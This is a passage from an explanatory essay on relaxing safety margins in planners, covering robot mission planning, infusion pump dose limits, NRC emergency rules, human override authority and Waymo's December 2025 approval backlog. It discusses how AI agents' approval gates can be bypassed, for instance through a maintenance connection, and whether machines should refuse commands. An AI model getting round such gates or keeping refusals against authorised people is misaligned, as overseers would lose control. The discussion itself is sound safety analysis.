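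The planner then checks whether the robot could meet every requirement no matter when in that range the eruption begins. The robot can wait at the site, start sampling when the eruption begins and leave half an hour later, so it doesn't have to follow a fixed timetable. A problem is dynamically controllable if some strategy that reacts to events as they happen always works. This problem isn't, because if the eruption began at 10:59, the robot would return at 12:14.

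The check also yields the conflict. The software represents the schedule as a network of time differences and searches for a loop of constraints that together require more time than there is. For the robot, the loop gives this condition:

mission length − latest eruption − sampling − return ≥ 0

In minutes, the left-hand side is 180 − 179 − 30 − 45, or −74. The plan is 74 minutes short, so one or more of those four quantities has to change to make up the time. A conflict in a larger network can contain several such expressions, and repairing one of them is enough to resolve it.

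CDCR then computes the cheapest repair. Users mark which constraints may change and attach a cost to changing each one. If Δ is the original risk bound and Δ′ the relaxed one, an optimiser minimises

f(Δ′ − Δ) + the sum of the costs of relaxing the time constraints

where f is the cost of accepting more risk. The solution must resolve every conflict found so far and keep the total risk within Δ′. The optimiser can also reallocate risk at no cost. The robot can reach the site by 8:45, so the plan can cover eruptions from 8:45 instead of 9:01. This cuts the early risk from 2.5 per cent to 0.6, and the late side can use the difference, which brings the latest eruption down from 10:59 to 10:51. Reallocation thus recovers eight of the 74 minutes, and the other 66 have to come from a relaxation. The software repeats the check with the new values, since solving one conflict can expose another, and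 it works through the candidates in order of cost.

In the paper's dialogue, the decision aid first proposes a mission of 4 hours 10 minutes, although 4 hours 6 minutes would be enough by the paper's own numbers. The scientist allows four hours at most. With that limit, the robot can handle an eruption as late as 10:45, 2.75 hours after the start. There is a 6.7 per cent chance of a later eruption and a 0.6 per cent chance of one before the robot arrives at 8:45, so the aid proposes raising the risk bound from 5 to 7.3 per cent. The scientist refuses. The aid then proposes shortening the return trip by six minutes, which lets the robot handle an eruption as late as 10:51 and brings the risk back to about 5 per cent, and the scientist accepts.

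Both refusals stay in force for the rest of the search. *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation* (Yu, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes how a later version of the method records them. "At most four hours" becomes a new condition, 240 − mission length ≥ 0, on the list of known conflicts. A refusal to accept more risk caps Δ′. The software then continues the search without restarting. The method is useful partly because people seldom write down all their requirements at the start, and a bad proposal can remind them of one they left out.

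### What the dialogue leaves to people

Cutting the return from 45 minutes to 39 is an ordinary override of a margin if the 45 minutes included some padding. If the robot really needs 45 minutes, it will still be late after any eruption later than 10:45, and the real risk is the 7.3 per cent that the scientist had just rejected. CDCR can't detect this. It relaxes whatever the user has marked as relaxable, so somebody who knows the vehicle has to decide which figures contain a margin.

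The penalties for relaxing each constraint also need to be set carefully. In an example from the 2017 paper, adding twenty minutes of mission time carries a penalty of 40 points, and cutting a survey from 60 minutes to 40 carries a penalty of 80. These numbers represent one scientist's preferences. If somebody set a low penalty for extra risk, the planner would propose extra risk first, and would still be correct to label it the relaxation with the lowest penalty.

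Rejecting a planner's proposals can also lead it to relax a constraint that nobody has thought to protect. In the same paper's second dialogue, about a methane seep, the software proposes a mission of 4 hours 26 minutes, then a risk of 20.85 per cent, and the scientist rejects both. Its third proposal stays within four hours and close to the original risk, but cuts the minimum survey time from 50 minutes to 24. A scientist can weigh that loss, but an operator who won't be using the data may accept it too easily.

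Yu and colleagues acknowledge two technical limits. Adding up the separate risks overstates the total, so the method can miss a feasible plan when the risk bound is tight. It also handles only one risk bound at a time, so it couldn't give the passengers in the p-Sulu example a loose bound for missing a stop and a strict one for entering a storm.

To test the speed of CDCR, Yu and colleagues generated 2,000 dives with random numbers of vehicles, task locations, risk bounds and mission lengths. They allowed 30 seconds for each, which they say is usually the longest users will wait. The software solved 1,640 of the dives when durations were uniformly distributed, meaning every value in a range is equally likely, but only 453 when they were normally distributed. Normal distributions make the optimisation step much harder, and that step can take 90 per cent of the computing time. Even so, the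 software solved most of the dives with normally distributed durations and fewer than 100 constraints, which is enough to describe a ten-hour survey by several robots.

The test measured computing time and had no human participants, so it can't show whether scientists choose better relaxations with the software than without it. The paper says the advisory system greatly reduced oceanographers' workload, but gives no measurements of the reduction.

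### Shadow prices

A shadow price is a simpler signal of how much a margin worsens a plan. It measures how much the best achievable result would improve if one constraint were slightly looser. If V(b) is the lowest value of the objective that a planner can reach with a limit set at b, the shadow price is −dV/db, the rate at which that value falls as b rises. Many optimisers calculate shadow prices while solving a problem.

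For the robot, the planner minimizes the risk of failure while keeping the mission length within a limit. All other requirements stay the same.

| Mission length | Risk of failure | Reduction from one more minute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 h | 69.8% | 1.17 points |
| 3 h 30 min | 31.5% | 1.17 points |
| 4 h | 7.3% | 0.43 points |
| 4 h 30 min | 1.2% | 0.06 points |

With a four-hour mission, a minute off the return trip is worth 0.43 points, the same as an extra minute of mission time. A minute off the outward trip is worth 0.06 points, because it helps only if the eruption comes very early. A supervisor can therefore see that engineers should look for ways to shorten the return trip.

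A constraint's shadow price, the rate at which relaxing it improves the best plan, holds only for small changes. At three hours, a rate of 1.17 percentage points a minute suggests that 55 more minutes would reduce the risk to 5 per cent, but it takes 66. The rate is also less useful when a planner must include a task whole or leave it out, as Perseverance's scheduler does. If an activity needs 50 more watt-hours to fit, the rate is zero because one extra watt-hour changes nothing, although 50 would let the activity in. The rate is also zero when two constraints each block the activity, since relaxing either one alone doesn't help. A conflict explanation would list both. If no plan meets all the constraints, there is no best result to improve, unless the planner minimizes the shortfall itself.

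A shadow price also cannot show how much of a constraint is safety margin and how much is a true limit. A high shadow price on the minimum battery charge means that the mission would gain from a lower minimum, but the minimum may include no margin.

### When the risk figure is wrong

The scientist in the dialogue rejected 7.3 per cent and accepted 5 per cent. That makes sense only if the figures are accurate enough to tell the two apart, and both depend on the assumed spread of eruption times. The next table keeps the two plans fixed and varies that spread.

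| True behaviour of the eruption | Risk with the 45-minute return | Risk with the 39-minute return |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| On average 15 minutes later than forecast | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| Standard deviation of 45 minutes instead of 30 | 20.6% | 17.6% |
| Equally likely at any time from 9:00 to 11:00 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

If the forecast is wrong by a quarter of an hour, the risk of either plan more than doubles, which matters far more than the two points the scientist was negotiating over. The last row uses the uniform distribution from the speed test, which covers two standard deviations either side of the average. With that distribution, the risk of the plan the scientist accepted is slightly higher than the figure the scientist refused. Yu and colleagues consider the normal curve a better model for the timing of natural events, but they also advise taking computing time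 into account when choosing a distribution. A distribution chosen to save computing time can therefore change the reported risk even if nothing about the volcano has changed.

An input error can do more damage. If somebody entered the 30 as a variance in square minutes, as the paper's wording might suggest, the standard deviation would be about 5½ minutes, and the software would report almost no risk for the four-hour mission.

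Leaving the figure out wouldn't solve the problem, because the scientist would then have to guess a probability that depends on the same unknown spread. The comparison between the plans is more reliable than the figures themselves, since the shorter return is two to five points safer in every row. This suggests relying on the model more for choosing between two similar relaxations than for deciding whether either meets a 5 per cent bound. Even the ranking could change if the plans were exposed to different dangers, such as early eruptions for one and late ones for the other.

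The decision aid's last proposal gave the range of eruption times that the plan would cover, 8:45 to 10:51, which is easier to check than a percentage. A volcanologist can judge whether an eruption at 11:00 is plausible without trusting any particular curve. A planner could show such a range beside every risk figure, along with the risk under two or three other assumptions. Recalculating the risk of a finished plan takes much less computation than searching for a new one.

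### Explanations in ordinary language

Scientists can't reply to most planners in ordinary language, and a list of conflicts may be too long for anyone to read. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) used a planning program to find the minimal conflicts and the smallest sets of goals that a user would have to give up. They used a language model to turn the user's question into a formal query and put the answer into words. For instance, if a parent asks how to find time to cook dinner, the system might answer that the family would have to skip the children's sports match.

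In a test of this, 131 people recruited online had up to 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The task had 19 possible goals, with 224 minimal conflicts among them and 313 minimal ways of resolving them all. One group chose from fixed questions and got answers built from templates. The other could also ask questions in their own words, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, handled the language. The average score was 20.8 out of 27 with the language model and 20.5 with the templates, a difference that was not statistically significant. People using the language model asked half as many questions and rated the explanations as more helpful.

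The participants felt better supported, but their plans were not measurably better. This is a reason for caution with overrides, because an authoriser who feels well informed may approve one more readily. The participants were members of the public choosing among goals in a single task, so the result may not apply to engineers relaxing safety margins.

Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the errors, the model asked for clarification unnecessarily or answered from the earlier conversation when the question needed a new calculation. The researchers did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate. For an override, this gap is more serious than the misread questions, because a fluent summary that names the wrong constraint could lead somebody to relax the wrong margin.

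*A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) gives the language model a larger role, in software that matches users' requests to available services. The model itself proposes at least one relaxation for each conflict, favouring the smallest change that would work. The user picks one option per conflict, and the software rechecks the request until no conflict remains. This catches a proposal that fails to remove the conflict, but not one that relaxes more than necessary, such as giving up twenty minutes of margin where six would have been enough. For safety margins, it seems better to let an optimiser calculate the size of the relaxation and show its figure, unedited, next to the language model's explanation.

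## Who may relax a margin, and which limits stay fixed

A planner can calculate that a plan needs the margin cut by six minutes, but someone with the authority to do so must approve the cut. At the depot, dispatchers may cut the thirty-minute margin to as little as ten minutes. If the manager also wants to approve any cut below twenty, dispatchers can go only as far as twenty on their own. Nobody, including the manager, can authorise less than ten on the day.

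The depot can't change the pharmacy's closing time, but somebody chose the ten-minute floor, and the manager can change it. She can do so only in the way she sets the base value, beforehand and with the trip records in front of her. On the afternoon itself she would see a parcel that needs to go and a risk that probably won't materialise, and almost any cut might look reasonable.

Software can enforce tiers like these. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of rules between a robot and the AI agent that plans its work. The rules can allow or deny each action the agent proposes, escalate it to a person, or modify it, for instance by lowering the speed and force of a grasp near people. The rules vary with the setting, so an action that runs without approval in simulation may need it on a real robot. Because the rules are separate from the agent, a factory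 can change who approves which actions without altering the agent.

### Placing a margin in a tier

Five questions help decide which tier a margin belongs in. One is how severe the harm would be if the reduced margin proved too small. A margin that protects against a crushed hand needs a different approver from one that protects against a late box of bandages, even if the two harms are equally unlikely. Another is whether anyone could undo the harm. A rover that ends the day with less charge than planned can recharge in the next day's sunlight, but not if its electronics froze overnight. Qin and colleagues point out that blocking a software message leaves no physical trace, whereas a robot that has dropped something must act again to make the scene safe.

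Who may relax a margin also depends on how soon the decision is needed. If a senior person can answer before the delay does any harm, there is little reason to let the operator decide alone. If the decision has to come within a minute, it falls to whoever is there or to a rule written in advance. A deadline does not count as an emergency if the machine can wait safely.

Who may relax a margin should also depend on who would bear the risk. For a dispatcher, risking a late-delivery penalty for the depot is different from risking that a patient misses an evening dose. When someone else would be hurt, the person who gains from relaxing the margin shouldn't be the only one to approve it.

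Lastly, somebody may know something the planner doesn't. If the pharmacist has just told the dispatcher by phone that she will stay until 17:20, the dispatcher is better placed than the manager to decide. (In this case it would be better still to correct the closing time in the planner and leave the margin alone.)

The table applies the questions to four margins. The tiers are judgements, and another organisation could reasonably choose differently.

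| Margin | Harm if it runs out | Can anyone undo it? | Time to ask | Who bears the risk | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van's buffer, ordinary load | Late delivery | Yes, by delivering again | Minutes | The depot | Dispatcher alone |
| Van's buffer, urgent drug on board | Missed dose | Perhaps not | Minutes | A patient | Dispatcher and manager |
| Rover's battery reserve | Frozen electronics | No | Hours | The mission | Senior engineer, down to a floor |
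| Distance between a robot arm and a worker | Injury | No | Seconds | The worker | Nobody during operation |

The answers can conflict when severity is high and time is short, because high severity is a reason to send the decision up to a senior person, while a shortage of time is a reason to leave it with the operator. Hospitals and nuclear plants handle this conflict differently.

### Soft and hard dose limits on infusion pumps

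An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse enters. Many pumps hold a drug library, where hospital pharmacists and clinicians set dose limits for each drug, often separately for each type of ward. The pump compares the nurse's entry with those limits. This puts two tiers of authority into one device, although the pump doesn't choose a treatment and needs no AI for this check.

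Suppose a drug has a soft limit of 10 units an hour and a hard limit of 25. A nurse who enters 12 gets a warning but can confirm the dose and start the infusion. If the nurse enters 120, they can't start the infusion and have to enter a different dose.

The pump can't distinguish a mistaken entry of 12 from the right dose for a patient who has built up a tolerance, but the nurse often can. If 95 of every 100 entries between the two limits are deliberate, a hard limit at 10 would delay 95 treatments to catch five errors. Far above the usual range, nearly every entry is likely to be a mistake, such as an extra zero, so the hospital loses little by blocking them all. A hard limit therefore belongs where legitimate doses become very rare. A soft limit must be close enough to normal doses to catch mistakes, but if it is so close that nurses see many needless warnings, they may confirm the next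 one without reading it.

In planning terms, passing the soft limit uses up part of the margin between an ordinary dose and a harmful one for a single infusion, without changing the value in the library. The hard limit sets the minimum margin. For some high-risk drugs, many hospitals also have a second nurse check the dose independently, which adds a middle tier outside the pump's own limits.

A hard limit will sometimes block a dose that a patient needs. The hospital then needs a slower way to approve exceptions, such as having a pharmacist and a senior doctor agree to them. Without one, staff may work around the limit. Some pumps let a nurse run an infusion outside the drug library, so a patient who needed slightly more than the hard limit would receive the drug with no dose limits at all.

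### The emergency rule for US nuclear plants

The licence of an American nuclear plant includes technical specifications, which set operating values and state what equipment must be working. Section 50.54(x) of the federal nuclear regulations lets the licence holder depart from these requirements in an emergency if the action is reasonable and "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety". The exception applies only when no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent".

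The rule is usable because it requires only that no lawful alternative be "immediately apparent". If the company had to show that none existed, the operators would have to check every option while conditions got worse. Under this wording, finding a lawful alternative a week later does not by itself show that the departure was wrong.

The nuclear rule restricts the purpose of a departure but not its size. On the infusion pump, a nurse can exceed the soft limit for any reason but can't exceed the hard one. Software can easily compare a dose with a limit, but it would have much more trouble determining whether an action is needed to protect the public, so the nuclear rule depends on a person's judgement and rank.

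Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. At a permanently shut-down plant, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft the regulator published for comment, explains that this is only the minimum rank. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement.

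Some people in the industry had questioned this because, under a security plan template that NRC staff had approved, the emergency director had to get a senior operator's approval. The NRC replied that a plant may require both people to agree but that the rule does not. This reading keeps a single chain of command, and nobody has to look for a second approver in an emergency. But it lets a manager without an operator's licence overrule the person trained to run the reactor. When both are in the room, asking both takes little time and brings the operator's knowledge into the decision.

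The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), part of a newer set of rules for commercial reactors, repeats the emergency test almost word for word. At some of these plants, a "generally licensed reactor operator" can give the approval instead of a senior operator.

### Relaxing a margin for safety or for output

A plant's technical specifications sometimes require a shutdown that wouldn't make anyone safer. The emergency rule doesn't cover this, because no immediate action is needed to protect the public. The company has to ask the regulator to hold off enforcing the requirement for a short time. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) sets out the conditions. The problem must be unexpected, temporary and not reasonably avoidable, and there must be no time to amend the licence. The regulator doesn't have to agree. A company that knew its equipment was deteriorating can't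 plan to ask for an exception once it breaks.

The request must give the safety basis, the compensating measures and the reason for the length of time, according to the NRC's *Information Collection* (2026). Compensating measures might include posting people to watch for fire or stopping other maintenance. The regulator expects about four requests a year, each taking about 150 hours of work to prepare. In an emergency, the senior operator needs no prior permission from the regulator.

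The NRC regards running at power and being fully shut down as the two safest states for a nuclear plant. Moving between them can add risk, so an unnecessary shutdown can itself be a hazard. But the company also earns money by staying at power, which is a good reason for the approver to be someone outside the company.

The guidance gives a formula for the added risk of damage to the reactor core:

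added probability = (frequency with the fault − normal frequency) × length of the exception

Suppose a broken cooling pump raises the estimated frequency of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000, and the company wants three extra days to repair it. The added probability is 4/100,000 × 3/365, or about 1 in 3 million. Finishing the repair in one day would cut the added probability to a third, as would a compensating measure that removed two-thirds of the extra frequency. An authoriser could use the same calculation for a planner's margin if someone can estimate the two frequencies.

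An exception must also cause "no net increase in risk". By the NRC's definition, the risk after compensating measures must not exceed the level the plant accepts during ordinary maintenance, so it can still be higher than it would have been without the fault. These details come from the December 2023 guidance. The NRC updated its guidance on these notices in July 2026, according to its *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026).

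One exception depends on neither safety nor output. Paragraph (dd) of the same eCFR section allows a departure in a national security emergency when it is immediately needed for national security objectives. Only a law or a presidential order can establish such an emergency, and the objectives must come from the national command authority through the regulator. People far above the plant's staff decide that the benefit justifies the departure, and the staff carry it out.

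Planners could separate requests in a similar way. A robotaxi supervisor might be able to act alone when reducing the car's distance from the kerb to let an ambulance through, but need a senior colleague's approval to reduce it so that the car finishes more trips. However, a supervisor could falsely give safety as the reason. The software can check that the request includes a reason, but it may take another person to check that the reason is true.

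### Who should have the last word

Most designs for shared control give the person higher authority. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models a person and an autonomous system that take turns controlling a machine. The person can take control without the system's agreement, but the system can get control back only if the person hands it over. The paper models changes of control, not changes to a safety margin, but the reasons for giving the person higher authority are much the same. Planners make mistakes and lack information, and nobody can correct a mistaken refusal without the power to reverse it. A person is also easier to hold accountable than a planner.

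The authority to override is worth less if the person seldom uses it. In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, an attempt to take over takes effort and succeeds with probability p. The attempt is worthwhile only when the expected benefit of human control is greater than the effort divided by p. If the attempt takes 2 units of effort and succeeds half the time, the benefit has to be more than 4 units. An inattentive supervisor with full formal authority may therefore add little safety. The model has not yet been calibrated on real operators.

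*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiment, sorts refusals by their reason and argues that some should stand. A user may override a refusal that protects only the user, or one based on law or ethics. A user may override a refusal that protects the machine or serves efficiency only in an emergency. If the command would endanger the surroundings, including other people, the user may not override the refusal, because a bystander can't consent to the risk in the way the user can. The machine must justify each refusal, and anyone who overrides one must show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability.

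The argument about bystanders is strong, because liability only compensates people after they have been harmed. The categories are harder to apply. In one of the paper's examples, a passenger forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital. The passenger may override a refusal based on the law, but not one based on danger to other drivers. The same turn may be both illegal and dangerous, so the outcome depends on which reason the taxi's system reports.

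Slavkovik and colleagues are also inconsistent about danger to the user. They would let a person override a refusal meant to protect that person, yet they give no choice to the blind owner of a robot guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car. The difference may be that the owner can't see the car and so doesn't know about the danger. In their other example, a surgeon insists on a risky approach that a medical robot refuses, but the person at risk is the patient. A strict ban on endangering others would also stop a nurse from exceeding a soft dose limit. Hospitals let nurses do this because the nurse is acting for the patient and may know why the dose is right.

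American law already lets an automatic system refuse a demand in one narrow case. Under the eCFR rules for newer reactors, a plant may vary its output to follow demand only if an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation. This applies to demands for power and not to an operator's emergency decision, so it doesn't settle whose decision would stand if the automatic system and the operator disagreed.

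Fixed floors resolve much of the dispute. When a planner refuses to go below ten minutes, it is enforcing the manager's earlier decision over a dispatcher's later one, so the decision is still a person's. The case is harder when a planner uses its own risk estimate to reject a reduced margin that is still above the floor. That estimate can be badly wrong, as the eruption example showed, so a person with the right authority should normally be able to overrule the planner after seeing its reasons.

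### Giving residents a say

So far the question has been whether the operator or the machine should decide, but the decision may harm other people. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a procedure for pausing automated control of electricity supply, building heating and traffic signals. A duty engineer could pause the system for up to four hours if there were immediate danger. A municipal controller could pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality crossed agreed thresholds. A civic board that included community members could pause it for up to 30 days. Any resident could request a pause, but only the controller or the board could grant the longer pauses.

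All three powers pause a system or switch it to a fallback that engineers have already tested. None relaxes a margin, but they show what authority for the people at risk might look like.

Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations. In an electricity shortage, the ordinary controller cut customers with medical or accessibility needs 5.61 times as heavily as other customers, relative to their demand. With the fallback, the ratio was 0.69. The total shortfall was 76.5 megawatt-hours in both cases, so the other customers' share rose from 26.8 to 62.3 megawatt-hours. At crossings, the median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 seconds to 55.9, while the average vehicle delay rose by 6 seconds. In a community centre, keeping the heating on for older people in the evening removed two hours of discomfort and used 77 kilowatt-hours more, about 1 per cent of the building's energy.

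The results are more informative about the fallbacks than about residents, because in the electricity and traffic cases thresholds triggered the change automatically, without a decision by any resident or board. The electricity fallback capped the difference between the two groups, so a large fall in the ratio was almost certain. All the data were synthetic, and Mushkani presents the figures as relative effects, not as forecasts for any city. Community organisations helped choose the measures and rehearse the procedure but did not endorse the thresholds.

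A board also can't meet in the fifteen minutes a dispatcher has, so the practical time for residents to influence how far a planner may relax its margins is beforehand, when somebody sets the floors and decides which relaxations need a second person. Letting residents pause a system is also easier to justify than letting them relax its margins, because a pause to a tested fallback usually puts fewer other people at risk.

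### Testing an approval gate

Tiers are of little use if the machine can act without waiting for an answer. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, their system blocked every high-risk request from a robot's AI agent that lacked the required human approval. They also checked 240,000 decision logs covering six methods. With their own method, no request reached the robot without passing two checks, one on whether the action was allowed there at all and one on its details.

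They also prove this, but the proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only through the gate. On a real machine, a maintenance connection or a second controller could bypass it. The gate can also make wrong decisions. In a separate measure, the system stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. Since nothing bypassed the gate, the rest presumably passed because the rules failed to recognise them as unauthorised.

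An approved action can also become unsafe later, for instance if somebody walks into the robot's workspace. The system's monitoring caught 61.3 per cent of violations that arose while an action was running. When conditions drifted, unsafe actions continued in 22.2 per cent of cases with the system and in every case without it.

The approvals were also simulated, so nobody read a request, weighed a risk or felt hurried by a queue of other requests. The test shows that software can make a robot obey a refusal, but not whether a person would have refused the right requests.

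### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act will require makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, once the duties for high-risk systems apply. These systems include safety components in the management of road traffic and electricity supply. A rover's planner or a depot's delivery software would probably fall outside the rule.

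The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article makes a second-person tier a legal requirement for identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

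Article 14 does not mention margins or set floors. Outside biometric identification, it does not state when a second person must agree. It also leaves open whether an operator must be able to relax a safeguard or the maker may lock it. Mushkani finds a related gap in the Act and several other rules on AI, none of which fully specifies who outside the operating organisation may interrupt a system, on what evidence, or what counts as a safe state.

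A maker could therefore probably comply with its wording while locking every margin, as long as the operator could reject the plan and stop the machine. If the depot's software worked that way, a dispatcher who needed fifteen minutes could not ask for a plan with that margin. She could hold the van only by taking manual control, which would remove even the ten-minute floor.

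## When approval requests outnumber the people answering them

When many machines request approval at once, the wait for an answer can do more harm than the mistake the approval was meant to prevent. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in San Francisco in December 2025.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage began at 13:09, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. The assistant advises the car but does not take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

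This worked for the first few hours. In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00, and that they had no notable trouble at dark signals until about 17:00. Then requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. At 17:46 the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service nine minutes later and began parking the cars or calling them back to the depot.

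The city had trouble reaching the company too. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The filing also reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to go and move it. This count doesn't measure the backlog, because some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and one car could stop several times.

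CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* instead attributes the problem to a 5G network failure that cut the cars' contact with Waymo. That may have happened in places, but it can't explain a surge of requests, since a car without a connection can't send one. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault.

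### A check has no size

A confirmation check can't be halved the way a dispatcher can cut a thirty-minute margin to fifteen. The assistant's answer covers one car at one junction, so the next car has to send a new request. The closest thing to an adjustable margin is the level of uncertainty at which a car requests confirmation.

The check was still much like a conservative margin. Waymo says it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages, but by December 2025 the fleet had grown too large for them.

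Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions with dead signals more decisively. Whether this adds risk depends on what the check was for. If a car asked because it couldn't tell a dead signal from one it couldn't see properly, the outage information largely removes the need to ask. But if the human assistant was also looking out for police directing traffic, who were present at some junctions that day, the information doesn't help, and dropping the check adds risk.

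### How a backlog grows

The figures in this example are invented. A company has 800 cars and 40 remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 80 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every 40 minutes. That makes 20 requests a minute, a quarter of what the staff can handle.

During a power cut, each car sends an approval request every five minutes, for a total of 160 a minute. The staff still answer 80 a minute, so the backlog grows by 80 every minute. If requests kept arriving at that rate, 800 would be waiting after ten minutes, and a new one would wait ten minutes for an answer.

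The backlog's growth would slow, because a stationary car doesn't reach new junctions. The backlog would level off with about 400 cars driving and 400 standing, each for about five minutes at a time. The staff could then keep up with the requests, but only because half the fleet had stopped in the road.

The company could not have foreseen this from its records. On ordinary days cars request approval for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry or a burst water main, so the number of requests in a minute stays close to 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Eighty requests in one minute would be more than 13 standard deviations above the average. But that calculation assumes the requests are independent, and in a power cut they aren't, because hundreds of cars ask for the same reason at the same time. Fog had the same effect on the van's five legs. Power cuts also hardly change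 the average, since five hours of them a year would raise it from 20 requests a minute to 20.08. A company that wants to keep its cars moving in a power cut therefore has to plan for the number of requests during one.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet, CBS News reports. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to a Reuters analysis in the Cyprus Mail. That is about 36 cars for each assistant.

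### More staff, priorities and a place to wait

Eighty assistants could keep up with 160 requests a minute, but on an ordinary day only ten of them would be busy at a time. Standby staff would cost less, but they would need time to start work, and in the example 200 cars are stopped within four minutes. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. The assistants could also answer in 15 seconds instead of 30, which would double their capacity but give them half as long to notice a problem.

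Priority rules can put the car blocking a fire engine first, though they don't increase the number of requests answered. Staff have to know which car that is, and in San Francisco the mayor was passing on locations by text message. The order also matters when robotaxis block one another, which law professor Bryant Walker Smith saw in pictures from that evening. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may approve a request from a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would, though he calls this speculation.

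A safe place to wait makes a backlog of requests less harmful, though no shorter. A car that waits at the kerb instead of in the middle of a junction delays its passenger but not other traffic. Smith has pushed for the industry's standard on driving automation to set a minimum for how safe a stop must be. In heavy traffic, however, a car may not be able to reach a free space at the kerb.

### Asking less often as the queue grows

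A company can also have its machines ask about fewer cases when the staff are busy. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, a draft paper, work out when an AI system should pass a case to a person. Each case has a risk score, and the system should pass it on when

expected cost of deciding alone ≥ cost of the person's time + cost of lengthening the queue by one case

The last term is a shadow price that rises with the length of the queue, so when the queue is longer, a case has to be riskier before the system asks. If the AI becomes less reliable, deciding alone becomes riskier, and the system should ask about more cases, provided the added risk outweighs the added crowding. A power cut can lengthen the queue and make the cars' own judgement less reliable at the same time. The system then has reasons to ask both less and more often, and which should prevail depends on losses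 that somebody has to estimate.

In the model, the company may also cap the risk that the AI takes on its own, which serves the same purpose as a minimum safety margin. Wang and Rachev prove that if cases above the cap arrive faster than the staff can answer them, no rule can both satisfy the cap and keep the queue from growing without end. The company then needs more staff or less work. Waymo reduced the work by suspending its service.

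Their test compares long-run averages, however, so it wouldn't have flagged the example fleet. The fleet averages 20.08 requests a minute, far below the capacity of 80, yet half the cars would have stopped during the power cut.

Wang and Rachev also simulated five people reviewing social media posts that an AI system was unsure about. A rule that responded to both the backlog and the AI's reliability cost 55 per cent less than a fixed threshold. A rule that ignored reliability cost only about 4 per cent more than the best one, so nearly all of the saving came from responding to the backlog. However, taking reliability into account cut severe errors from 4.65 per cent to 2.54 per cent.

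The fixed threshold was a weak baseline. It hardly used the five reviewers, who had 0.22 cases between them on average, and its severe error rate was 41 per cent. The paper also gives the reviewers' joint capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, although five people at 1.2 each could handle only 6. It assumes reviewers never make mistakes, which is unlikely when they are confirming hundreds of junctions in a row.

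### One approval for many cars

A person can approve a whole class of cases within a stated area and period instead of answering each car. For example, cars inside a marked district might be allowed to treat any fully dark signal as a four-way stop without asking, until 22:00. If three-quarters of the 160 requests a minute are of this kind, only 40 a minute remain, and the cars already waiting with that question can go. Cars would still have to ask about anything else, such as a flashing signal or an officer in the junction.

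Waymo has built something close to this. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company could now tell the fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The January filing contains only the weaker claim that marking a blackout region reduces the number of requests. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden surges in requests. During the December outage, it suspended service nearly an hour after the surge began.

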